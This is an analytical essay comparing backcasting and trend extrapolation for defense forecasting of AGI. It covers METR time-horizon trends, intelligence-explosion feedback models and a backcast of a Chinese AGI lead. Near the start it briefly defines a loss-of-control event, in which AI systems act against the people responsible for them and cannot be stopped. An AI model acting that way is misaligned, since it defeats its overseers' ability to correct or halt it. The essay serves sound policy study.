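# Working backward from AGI end states and projecting forward from trends in defense foresight

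## The two methods and where they came from

Foresight is the organised study of possible futures to inform decisions taken now. Defense establishments and the institutes that advise them have practised it since the early Cold War, and they now apply it to advanced AI. An analyst can start from the present and ask what happens if AI progress continues as it has, or start from an imagined future, such as one in which a rival has artificial general intelligence in 2029, and ask how it came about. Both methods cover the same few years, but they draw on different evidence and are prone to different errors.

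### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it roughly this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from RAND, the American policy research organisation. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the human authors checked and revised it.) Definitions vary, and forecasts depend heavily on which one is used. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labor, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. Both dates may look late today, but they are 69 years apart in the same survey. An analyst can therefore use "a rival has AGI in 2029" as a starting point only after specifying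 what the rival has.

Backcasting means starting from a specified future outcome, wanted or unwanted, and working back to the steps that would lead there. The outcome is called the end state. Defense analysts might pick one country's lead in AGI, a government takeover of a private lab, or a loss-of-control event, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and nobody can readily stop them. Backcasting is called normative when the planner wants to bring the outcome about.

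Working forward can mean a calculation or a story. In forward extrapolation, which is the calculation, the analyst projects a measured trend into the future, assuming that it continues in a stated way. One popular trend in AI is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, of nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025. If the horizon starts at five hours and doubles every six months, a rate assumed here only for illustration, it is 5 × 2^(t/6) hours after t months. It reaches 160 hours, about a working month, after five doublings, or two and a half years. If it doubles every four months instead, it reaches 160 hours in twenty months.

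A forward scenario is a story about the future, written period by period from the present, with each step following from the last. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a well-known example. The form owes much to Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND. According to EBSCO's reference entry on scenario analysis, Kahn saw a scenario as a way to work out, step by step, how an outcome could occur, and to find the alternatives at each step that could advance, stop or redirect the process.

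The time-horizon arithmetic also helps to distinguish two kinds of abrupt change that are easily confused. A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. Suppose the horizon has been doubling every six months and a new model moves it from 5 hours to 40 overnight, after which growth resumes at the old pace. That jump is three doublings, or a discontinuity of a year and a half. An acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress without a single jump, as when the doubling time falls from six months to three and stays there. Eighteen months later, both series stand at 320 hours, where the old trend would have given 40. A planner would still much rather face the acceleration, because within six months someone can notice that the horizon is at 20 hours when the old trend predicts 10, whereas the series contains no warning before a jump.

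Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or outcome on later judgement. It can affect either method, since a trend line is a starting value and an end state is a starting outcome. A related bias is the explanation effect, in which people judge an outcome more likely after explaining or imagining how it could happen. This seems a particular problem for backcasting, which consists mostly of explaining how an outcome came about, though a vivid forward scenario might well have the same effect on its readers.

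### Energy policy and the origin of backcasting

*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024), a history of the field, traces the method to the "normative forecasting" of the late 1960s, in which planners set a goal and derived the technology program from it. The Apollo program is the standard example. Kahn and others had done scenario work at RAND for the American military even earlier. Backcasting became a named method later, during an argument about power stations.

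In October 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins, then the British representative of the campaign group Friends of the Earth, published *Energy Strategy* (Lovins, 1976) in *Foreign Affairs*. The article compared two energy futures for the United States, which he called the hard path and the soft path. He extrapolated the hard path by combining recent projections to 2000 from federal agencies, Exxon and an electricity industry body, and extending them to 2025. The country was using about 75 quadrillion British thermal units ("quads") of primary energy a year, and most official projections for 2000 were between 130 and 170 quads. Lovins estimated that this would require 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000 and a similar number of very large coal-fired stations.

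Lovins worked out the soft path backward from an economy that runs almost wholly on renewable energy in 2025, and that end state set the deadlines for the earlier steps. Renewable sources would take decades to spread, so the country would need fossil fuels in the meantime. Those fuels would last long enough only if demand stopped climbing, so the country had to double the efficiency of its energy use by about 2000. Demand would then be about 95 quads that year and fall afterwards. The spread of renewable sources also had to be well under way before the worst of the decline in oil and gas.

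Lovins also had a complaint about the hard path that bears on any trend projection governments act on. Planners who expect demand to double build for doubled demand, and the money and years they spend doing so can't go to the alternative. Lovins called this "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy".

In 2012 RMI, Lovins's own institute, reviewed the soft path and found that the United States was using half the energy it would have used at 1975 levels of energy productivity, close to the soft-path curve. It also conceded that the country still relied on fossil fuels. By this account, which comes from an interested party, the soft path did well on demand and badly on supply. Working backward may not deserve much credit for the demand figure, however. Lovins built it from engineering estimates of what insulation, better engines and the reuse of waste heat could save. The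 same article cites a group at Oak Ridge that corrected the standard projections for demographic and economic trends, assumed a much more modest conservation program, and arrived at 101 to 126 quads for 2000, with the lower end more likely. The group used an ordinary forward projection with better inputs, and its result was not far from Lovins's.

Lovins spoke of backward-looking analysis. The present name comes from John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, whose *Energy backcasting* (1982) turned the soft-path studies into a general method: set the policy goals, then determine how they could be met. By the time of Robinson (1990), in *Futures under glass*, the method covered environment and development problems at the national level, over periods of 20 to 100 years. The article's subtitle offers "a recipe for people who hate to predict", and Robinson did mean it as a recipe. The analyst

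1. determines the objectives;
2. specifies goals, constraints and targets;
3. describes the present system;
4. specifies the exogenous variables, meaning the conditions that the plan has to take as given;
5. works out the scenario that connects the present to the targets;
6. assesses the impacts of that scenario.

In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) applied a close variant of this recipe to the Danish Region of Zealand. Their end state was a region that supplies itself entirely from its own renewable energy in 2050. They measured consumption in 2008 at 96 petajoules. If the trend continued, they expected demand to reach 187 petajoules by 2050, more than the 129 petajoules of local renewable energy available. Savings and efficiency measures could reduce demand to 75 petajoules, which local supply could meet with some margin for conversion losses. They therefore concluded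 that efficiency was the key to the plan.

Of those numbers, the 187 is a trend projection and the 129 is an estimate of future resources. Without them, the backcast could not have tested feasibility. Backcasting replaces the forecast of the outcome, but it still requires forecasts of nearly everything else, and errors in those forecasts carry over into the backcast.

The usual reference on when to use backcasting is Karl Dreborg's 1996 article *Essence of Backcasting*. Kishita and colleagues, drawing on Dreborg among others, list complex problems, conflicts of values between the people affected, and situations that call for change to a whole system. Mander and colleagues (2008), also citing Dreborg, add that long-term problems such as climate change require responses that move society off its long-term trends. Holmberg and Robert (2000), in *Backcasting*, say the method helps when present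 trends are part of the problem. A projection of rising emissions is useful as a warning, but a planner who treats those emissions as fixed has already assumed that the policy to cut them will fail. In Höjer's version of the method, the planner first checks whether the goal looks reachable without structural change, and if it does, ordinary planning is enough.

LeRoy, a supporter of backcasting, argued in connection with a futures project for the Georgia Basin in British Columbia that the method is good at describing alternative futures but often has only a weak link to present policy decisions. This is a serious criticism because the method's appeal is that it works back to the present.

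### Three questions about the future

By the 2000s futures researchers had many competing ways to classify their studies. The one that lasted comes from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), which sorts studies by what the user wants to know. Predictive studies answer "what will happen?", explorative studies "what can happen?", and normative studies "how can a specific target be reached?". The paper divides normative studies into those where people can reach the target within existing structures and those where they have to break those structures first. Backcasting belongs to the second group.

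Forward extrapolation fits under "what will happen?", and most forward scenarios fit under "what can happen?", even if readers tend to take them as predictions. The scenario in which a rival has AGI in 2029 is harder to place. The analyst fixes an end point and works back from it, as in a normative study, but does not want to reach it and is asking whether and how it can happen, which is an explorative question. Kishita and colleagues allow for such cases by letting a backcast start from a desirable *or undesirable* end point. Much of the older literature does not cover undesirable ones. Robinson wrote of desirable futures, and nearly all the practical advice since then assumes that participants want to reach the end point.

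### What changes in defense use

The Region of Zealand had little formal authority over energy. Its plan depended on municipalities, utilities and state agencies, but the region could at least talk to them. In a defense backcast, an adversary takes some of the steps and conceals them.

Shortly before 2029, the rival must have trained an AGI system or stolen one. If it trained one, it had the chips and the electricity some time earlier, and before that it had bought the chips, learned to make them, or found a method that needed fewer. The analyst cannot choose among these branches the way a planner chooses between wind and biogas, and can only judge which of them the rival could and would take. The exercise therefore yields signposts instead of a plan. These are observable events that would show movement toward a particular end state. It may also reveal points at which the analyst's own side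 could interfere. Some branches are easier to detect than others. A giant data center is hard to hide during construction, but a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, may leave no trace that the owner notices.

Intelligence agencies have long had a similar technique. In "What If?" analysis, one of the twelve methods in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), the analyst assumes that an unexpected event has already occurred, explains how it could have happened, and uses the explanation to identify signposts to watch for. The analyst starts from an outcome people have dismissed, whereas normative backcasting starts from one they want and identifies actions to take. RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which players start in a crisis and then return to the present, apply much the same idea in a group.

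Nate Huber, a former FBI intelligence analyst, gives a worked example in the US Army War College's online journal *War Room*. Huber assumes a terrorist attack with carfentanil, a very potent opioid, and works backward, varying how organised and how technically skilled the attackers are. This gives four versions of the event, each with its own indicators. A large, skilled group makes conspicuous purchases and sends several people to watch several sites. A skilled person working alone does little that anyone would notice. Some indicators fit more than one version, so police who spotted them would know that something was wrong but not what. The example seems realistic about what the technique can deliver, including how little warning it would give of a skilled person working alone.

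Huber also says the technique reduces cognitive bias by directing attention to the lead-up to an event and away from its consequences. It may, but RAND researchers who reviewed the use of structured techniques in American intelligence found that the agencies had made little effort to check whether any of them improved analysis. The explanation effect suggests the technique could also backfire, because an analyst who spends a week explaining how an unlikely event came about may come to think it more likely than it is.

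### The two questions

Sarma and colleagues want defense planners to prepare for AGI as they prepare for a war over Taiwan, without waiting for agreement on how probable it is. They also urge planners not to anchor on comfortable futures that seem probable, and to use monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. Those last two recommendations correspond to the most important questions about the methods compared here: which ties analysts more tightly to outcomes they already expected, and which copes better with abrupt changes in AI progress.

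Each method has a suspected weakness that needs to be tested against evidence. Extrapolation assumes the trend will continue, so it should fail when the trend breaks. Backcasting starts from a conclusion, so it should make analysts more convinced of that conclusion. No single kind of evidence can test both. Formal argument can settle what follows from a trend or an assumed outcome, but not how real analysts behave. Controlled experiments can measure how assuming an outcome changes people's estimates, but usually on tasks much smaller than a national strategy. Forecasting track records come closest to a real test, but they mostly cover forward projections, because backcasters seldom commit to a probability that anyone could score. For backcasting on the scale that governments use, the evidence is mainly policy exercises and published scenarios, which show what outcomes the designers chose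 and what the participants did with them.

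## Theory: what a projected trend can say about a sudden change

The simplest projection of AI progress needs two numbers, a starting value and a doubling time. If the time horizon is h0 today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/d)

An analyst who wants a date can solve for time instead. The horizon reaches a larger value H after d × log2(H/h0) months, which is the number of doublings remaining times the length of each. The formula assumes that the measure means the same thing at H as at h0, and that the doubling time stays at d until then.

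### What the time horizon measures

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model can complete at a given success rate. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models tested, had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. The best horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. If the results carry over to real software work, the trend implies that within five years AI will automate many software tasks that take a person a month.

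According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors first attempt each task, and the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts becomes the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter.

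A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times are also closer to those of a new contractor than to those of an employee who already knows the system. For a defense analyst, the biggest limitation is the choice of tasks. Nearly all of them are self-contained problems in software, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can score, and METR found that agents do worse on messier work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the trend projects a one-month horizon by a certain date, that date therefore applies to tidy software tasks that would take a person a month. Predicting AGI from it requires a further argument.

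### The same formula with different doubling times

A working month is more exactly 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. To reach that from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, the horizon has to grow 33.4 times, which is 5.06 doublings. That takes about 35 months if each doubling takes seven months, and about 20 months if each takes four. The model was released in November 2025, so the horizon would reach a working month in autumn 2028 at the slower rate and in summer 2027 at the faster one.

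The doubling time depends on which years the analyst fits. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days over the whole history, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports on METR's update of November 2026, in which the best models finish tasks that take a person about a working week and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. If that week is 40 hours, a working month is 2.06 doublings away.

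| Trend used | Doubling time | Months from 5 to 167 hours | Months from 40 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 35 | 14 |
| 2024 only | 185 days | 31 | 13 |
| 2025 only | 135 days | 22 | 9 |
| Latest figure | 3.6 months | 18 | 7 |

Errors in the starting value matter less than errors in the doubling time. If the true horizon is half what METR measured, the wait grows by one doubling time, but if the doubling time is wrong by a factor of two, so is the entire wait. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated that uncertainty about task lengths might inflate the best models' 50 percent horizons, and that correcting for it would cut them by about 30 percent, though it couldn't rule out any cut from zero to 60 percent. A 30 percent cut adds about half a doubling, or under four months on the slow trend. The two errors are linked, however, because the inflation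 mainly affects the most capable models, so correcting it would also lower the recent end of the series and lengthen the recent doubling time.

The choice of tasks also affects the slope. METR revised its task suite in January 2026, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR (2026) acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks, and that it had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest.

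An analyst can't tell from the curve fit which window is right. A long window has more data but may average over two different periods, and a short one might rest on a handful of models. To choose between them, the analyst has to decide whether something about AI development changed in 2024, which is a question about causes. Sarma and colleagues gave both answers. They expected agents to handle week-long projects by the late 2020s on the long-run trend, and by late 2026 or early 2027 on the recent one. The recent-trend forecast proved about right for software tasks.

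### Why the curve has no jump in it

An exponential grows by the same factor in every equal period. Changing d makes it steeper or flatter, but no value of d makes it jump. An analyst who fits an exponential will therefore never forecast a discontinuity, so the lack of one in the forecast is not evidence about AI.

Other formulas do allow sudden growth. A hyperbola, such as A/(T − t), rises without limit as t approaches T. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential fits on models released between early 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fit was much the best. This is decent evidence about those six years but weaker evidence about the next three, because the early part of a hyperbola looks much like an exponential when T is far off. METR notes that if you fit a curve that levels off using only its early part, small differences in the data can produce wildly different estimates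 of the ceiling. Estimates of T should be sensitive to small differences in the same way.

A jump might also be hard to recognise after it had happened. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its task suite couldn't give reliable readings above 16 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the seven-month rate, so a jump equal to a year's progress could fit inside it. METR has added longer tasks since then, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

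The opposite risk is seeing a change in pace that didn't occur. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that the time a task takes humans is a good overall guide to how difficult it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A model series that improved steadily could appear to speed up or slow down as its time horizon passed through that range.

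### Thresholds

Smooth progress on individual steps can abruptly change how often a whole operation succeeds. Suppose a cyber operation has 20 steps, any failed step ruins it, and failures are independent. An AI that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the operation 12 percent of the time (0.9^20). At 99 percent per step, it completes the operation 82 percent of the time.

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same idea to METR's data. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by one 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon should then be about 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as roughly 55 minutes for the 50 percent horizon and 20 for the 80 percent horizon.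 Ord's rule would give 18 minutes for the latter, which is close, but this is only one model. By the same rule, a model with a 50 percent horizon of five hours has a 99 percent horizon of a little over four minutes. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons, because it would need many more tasks, all very short. So military users who need a system to work nearly every time are interested in the part of the curve with the least data.

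In calendar time, the threshold produces a steep rise in the success rate, not a strict discontinuity. Suppose the error rate per step starts at 20 percent and halves every four months. The chance of completing the 20-step operation is then about 1 percent at the start, 12 percent after four months, 36 percent after eight and 60 percent after a year. An agency that tested the AI annually would find that it almost always failed at one review and succeeded more often than not at the next. An agency that tested it every quarter would see the rise coming. The climb from 10 percent to 90 percent takes about four and a half halvings of the error rate, or about a year and a half at this pace. Tasks with more steps begin the climb later but take almost as long to complete it.

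Sarma and colleagues cite Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) on abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew. When researchers scored the probability a model gave to the right answer, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, the sudden transitions became smooth improvement. An analyst who gives partial credit therefore gets a warning that pass/fail scoring would not give, even if the operation itself is pass/fail.

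The useful threshold also depends on the consequences of failure. With a 12 percent success rate, an attacker who can try 20 times unnoticed has a better than 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A planner whose operation has to work the first time may wait years longer for the same technology. So two sides with identical models could cross their thresholds at very different dates, and a single projected horizon doesn't give either date.

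The weak point in this arithmetic is the assumption that failures are independent. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that don't reason before answering, while Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed fairly stable through 100 turns when it did reason. METR's results suggest a bigger departure from independence. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3 percent of the time.

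So failure seems to depend largely on the particular task. The model can do it or it can't, and more attempts make little difference. A new model could therefore suddenly succeed at any single task, such as finding a flaw in one kind of control system, while the average across a hundred tasks stayed on its usual trend. An adversary needs only that one task, so a smooth METR chart doesn't rule out this kind of surprise.

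### Feedback from AI that does AI research

A threshold leaves the underlying trend alone. Feedback changes the trend, because better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI.

The standard simple model concerns software, meaning the algorithms and training methods that determine how much capability a lab gets from a given amount of computing power ("compute"). Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling cumulative input makes software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple cumulative input to double software efficiency.

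Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research per month is proportional to software efficiency. For each doubling of efficiency:

1. Cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one did.
2. The AI is twice as productive as it was during the last doubling.
3. The time needed is therefore the previous time multiplied by 2^(1/r) / 2, which is 2^(1/r − 1).

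If r is above 1, this factor is below 1, and each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, the series is an ordinary exponential. The table uses an assumed first doubling time of 12 months.

| r | Successive doubling times, in months | Where the series leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Slows down sharply |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2 | Slows down gradually |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
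| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | Converges near month 110 |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | Converges near month 41 |
| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | Converges near month 30 |

"Converges" means infinitely many doublings fit before that date. Software must have some limit, so r has to fall eventually, and no real system can double infinitely many times. But the model can produce very sudden growth before r falls. At r = 2, the first four doublings take 31 months and the next six take nine months, with no jump in the inputs.

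The research group Forethought built a fuller version of this model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). This version adds the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance to the limits of software. Its estimates of r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central guess of 1.2. Forethought estimated about a 60 percent chance that the process would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

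That range for r covers most of the table, from a sharp slowdown to runaway growth within three years. Early observation wouldn't quickly narrow it. The second doubling takes 10.7 months at r = 1.2 and 13 months at r = 0.9, and the error bars on current measures of AI progress are too wide for anyone to confidently tell those apart in time. Estimates of r also come largely from how past research effort related to past software gains, so the feedback model still depends on extrapolation, in its estimate of r.

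An r below 1 isn't very reassuring either, because the initial speed-up still brings later gains forward. Suppose software efficiency has been doubling every 12 months, full automation cuts the doubling time to four months, and r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, and the seventh takes over 11 months. But all seven together take about 50 months, compared with 84 at the old pace.

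### The dispute over compute

Labs also need compute for their experiments, and they can't copy chips the way they can copy AI researchers. To include compute in the formula, suppose that doubling labour while compute stays fixed multiplies research output by 2^a, where a is between 0 and 1. Each doubling time is then the previous one multiplied by 2^(1/r − a), so progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. With Forethought's central estimate of 1.2 for r, a has to be above 0.83. If doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 50%, a is 0.58 and each doubling takes longer than the last.

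Some economists hold the strongest bottleneck view, that additional labour makes little difference unless compute growth speeds up too. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that recent evidence rules this out. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress there was about twice as fast as before, probably mainly because of AI's own contribution to research. Compute growth had not accelerated. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the estimate's confidence interval as 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

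Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and thinks this was always the most plausible version of the view. That seems right, because the evidence concerns the value of a at today's ratio of labour to compute, and that value could fall as labs add AI researchers without adding chips. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, so researchers couldn't discover them on a fixed stock of chips however hard they tried.

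Davidson therefore concludes that the evidence strongly favours earlier full automation of AI research, but only moderately favours an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating afterwards. Davidson is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027* and maintains its own timelines model. But even without one, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, and thinks society couldn't handle that.

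Simpler models may be enough to estimate when automation arrives. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model that stops at near-full automation of AI research. Stopping there avoids the most contested value of r, which applies after that point, but it also leaves out the period when a defense planner would have most reason to worry.

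### Do stories handle breaks better than models?

In RAND's review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues say that trend extrapolation assumes continuity and can't predict discontinuities. They suggest that narrative and simulation-based methods may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from trend. Their criticism of curve fitting is correct, for the reasons given above, but their argument is less convincing as a general contrast between stories and quantitative models.

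The same review describes a counterexample, Davidson's 2023 model of AI progress. The model estimates a range of speeds at which AI might go from human level to far beyond it, based on how readily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient. Under a wide range of assumptions, the transition from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that replaces the researchers could take a few years instead of decades, even though all the inputs change smoothly. The review criticizes the model because uncertain parameters dominate the result and nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested it. Those criticisms are fair, but a narrative depends on the same uncertain assumptions and leaves them unstated.

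The feedback formula also limits how quickly doubling times can shrink, which a story can't do. However large r is, the factor 2^(1/r − 1) stays above one half, so each doubling takes more than half as long as the one before it. If the last doubling took 12 months, the next takes more than six and the one after that more than three, and the time left before the formula reaches infinity is always longer than the last doubling took. A planner who could measure software efficiency inside the leading labs would therefore get some warning of a speedup caused by feedback alone, though perhaps not much. In this field's terms, feedback produces an acceleration, and a discontinuity needs some other cause.

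That also makes the argument over "slow" and "fast" takeoff matter somewhat less. Paul Christiano, whose definition the RAND review cites, calls a takeoff slow if the economy doubles its output over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A series that starts with a four-year doubling and has r = 2 passes through doublings of 34, 24 and 17 months before it reaches 12, so it counts as slow even though its growth is runaway.

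Only people who can see the series get the warning. The RAND review points out that rapid gains could happen inside a lab before it deploys anything. Suppose a lab's best model doubles its horizon every four months, and the lab publishes nothing for a year. Outsiders will see an eightfold jump at the next release, even though progress inside the lab was smooth. For an intelligence analyst watching a foreign lab, this may be the most likely source of an apparent discontinuity, and fitting a better curve wouldn't help.

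A modeller can also include true discontinuities, much as insurers do with catastrophes. If the chance of a large breakthrough is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one in three years is 27 percent, and the modeller can add the jump to the trend with that probability. But the modeller needs some basis for the 10 percent. A narrative avoids this problem by not giving a number, but that doesn't help a reader who has to decide how much to spend on the possibility.

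The review's evidence for narratives is thin. It notes that science fiction explored cyberspace, ubiquitous social media and the attention economy before they existed, but it doesn't count the imagined technologies that never arrived. Without that count, a few successes are weak evidence that fiction predicts anything. A stall in AI progress would also be a break from trend, and the review mentions several possible causes, including a credit squeeze, public backlash and regulation, but it declines to develop a stagnation scenario in detail.

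Writing a narrative is probably a better way to find causes that the equations omit. The feedback model has no variable for a government seizing a lab or a spy copying the lab's best model. A writer who has to say what happens each month is more likely to think of such events than someone adjusting r. Once the writer has described an event, a modeller can often estimate its consequences. If a rival is 12 months behind and steals the leader's current model, the gap in deployed capability falls to roughly zero on the day of the theft, and how quickly it reopens depends on the rival's chips and researchers.

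## Theory: what reasoning back from an assumed outcome can establish

A backcast can assume that a theft, government seizure or breakthrough has already happened, so the analyst doesn't have to forecast it. Working backward then helps identify what must happen before the end state and what would be enough to bring it about. Estimating how likely the end state is requires probabilities from another source. Readers may miss this limit because a finished backcast has dates, a sequence of events and an ending, which can make it look much like a forecast.

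### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

A step is necessary if the end state can't occur without it. A set of steps is sufficient if the end state follows once all of them happen. Chips are necessary for a rival to train its own AGI, but they aren't sufficient, since many countries have chips and no prospect of AGI. Stealing a finished model and having the chips to run it may be sufficient to get a working copy, but theft isn't necessary, because the rival might train a model of its own.

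An analyst tests whether a step is necessary by trying to write a path to the end state that leaves it out. The analyst tests whether a set of steps is sufficient by supposing that they have all happened and trying to explain why the end state still hasn't. Both tests depend on imagination, because an analyst will call a step necessary if they can't think of a route without it, and will call a set of steps sufficient if they can't think of an obstacle.

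In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue for a stable enough global security architecture on the grounds that a good AI ecosystem would be impossible without one. If they are right, planners should work on stability. It doesn't follow that stability would produce the ecosystem, or that either is likely.

Once an analyst has written down the steps to an end state, the probabilities of those steps limit how likely the end state can be. It can't be more likely than any step it requires, or less likely than any complete path that leads to it. For example, if nationalising a lab requires a new law, and that law has a 30 percent chance of passing, nationalisation has at most a 30 percent chance. The analyst still has to forecast the law's chance of passing from polls, precedent or expert judgement.

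The same arithmetic shows why a detailed path can mislead. Suppose a path has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Each step is likely, but the whole path has only a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). With ten such steps, it has an 11 percent chance. Adding detail usually makes a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less likely. The 33 percent covers only that one path, however, and other paths may lead to the same end state. If all five steps are necessary for the outcome, a government can prevent it by blocking any one of them.

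### How a jump gets into a backcast

Suppose an analyst assumes that a rival has AGI at the end of 2029, and that building the data center takes two years and training takes six months. Construction must then have begun by the middle of 2027. If the analyst has seen no construction by then, they can rule out that scenario, provided the construction estimate is right and the rival can't hide the site.

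If the analyst now assumes that the rival also discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the computing power, existing data centers are enough. The construction step disappears, and the last deadline is the start of training in mid-2029. Satellite pictures of building sites would give no warning of such a jump, so an agency worried about it needs sources inside the research community. But the analyst assumed both the breakthrough and the year 2029, so the reasoning provides no evidence about whether or when the breakthrough will happen. An analyst can use a backcast to prepare for a discontinuity, but not to identify one or predict its date.

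Danzig (2011) argues in *Driving in the Dark* that predicting when something will happen is harder than predicting what will happen. One of his cases is Niall Ferguson's study of bond prices before the First World War. People had discussed a European war for decades, and investors had that end state in mind. They still missed its date, as bond prices did not fall significantly in the weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand.

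A jump can also invalidate a finished backcast. The construction step was necessary only while training needed that much computing power. Backcasting can therefore fail when trends break, as extrapolation does, because its lists of necessary steps usually depend on unstated assumptions about present-day technology.

### An AGI lead

Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, call the threshold for AGI unknown and potentially unknowable. Nobody can then judge whether "China gets AGI first" has come true, and two analysts who work back from it may be working back from different things. An end state should meet the standard that Hines, Schutte and Romero, in *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting*, quote for signposts: reasonable people would agree on whether it has happened. One version that comes close is:

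> As of 31 December 2029, a Chinese developer has had for at least six months an AI system that completes 80 percent of a fixed set of remote professional projects to the clients' satisfaction, and no developer elsewhere has had one that completes 50 percent.

The numbers are arbitrary, and the test is narrower than AGI because it covers only work that people do at a computer. But someone with access to the systems could check it.

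The assumed outcome requires that the Chinese developer had the system by the end of June 2029 and stayed ahead for the next six months. During that time, no one elsewhere could have trained, bought or stolen anything comparable. This second condition is much easier to forget because it consists of things that don't happen.

One of those things is sabotage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument that the United States will not develop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability, a higher bar than AGI) on its own, because China would sabotage the project or threaten to. The same logic applies to any pair of rivals, so a Chinese lead would require that the United States either not attempt sabotage or fail at it.

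The training run, the chips, the electricity and the researchers all have to come before June 2029. Theft alone can't produce this end state, because a stolen copy closes a gap without creating a lead. Theft looked important when the end state was only that a rival has AGI, so the exact wording of the end state matters a good deal.

Most of the visible signposts are differences between the two countries. If both countries' models improve at the same rate, no lead is forming, however fast that rate is. An analyst could track how many months Chinese models take to match American ones on tests that neither side has seen, and how much computing capacity each side has under construction. The first measure would leave out models that labs have not released.

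Even a correct forecast of who leads in AGI might not tell planners who will hold lasting power. In a 2026 analysis of resilience, RAND argues that firms or nations that lose the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead afterwards if they handle its risks and disruptions better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports on a September 2025 meeting of about 80 officials and experts. Participants thought that competitiveness may depend less on who builds the best model first than on who spreads good-enough AI through the economy, which China says is its emphasis. If so, an AGI lead is not sufficient for lasting power and may not be necessary either. An analyst who fears lasting Chinese dominance should make that the end state and treat an AGI lead as one possible step towards it.

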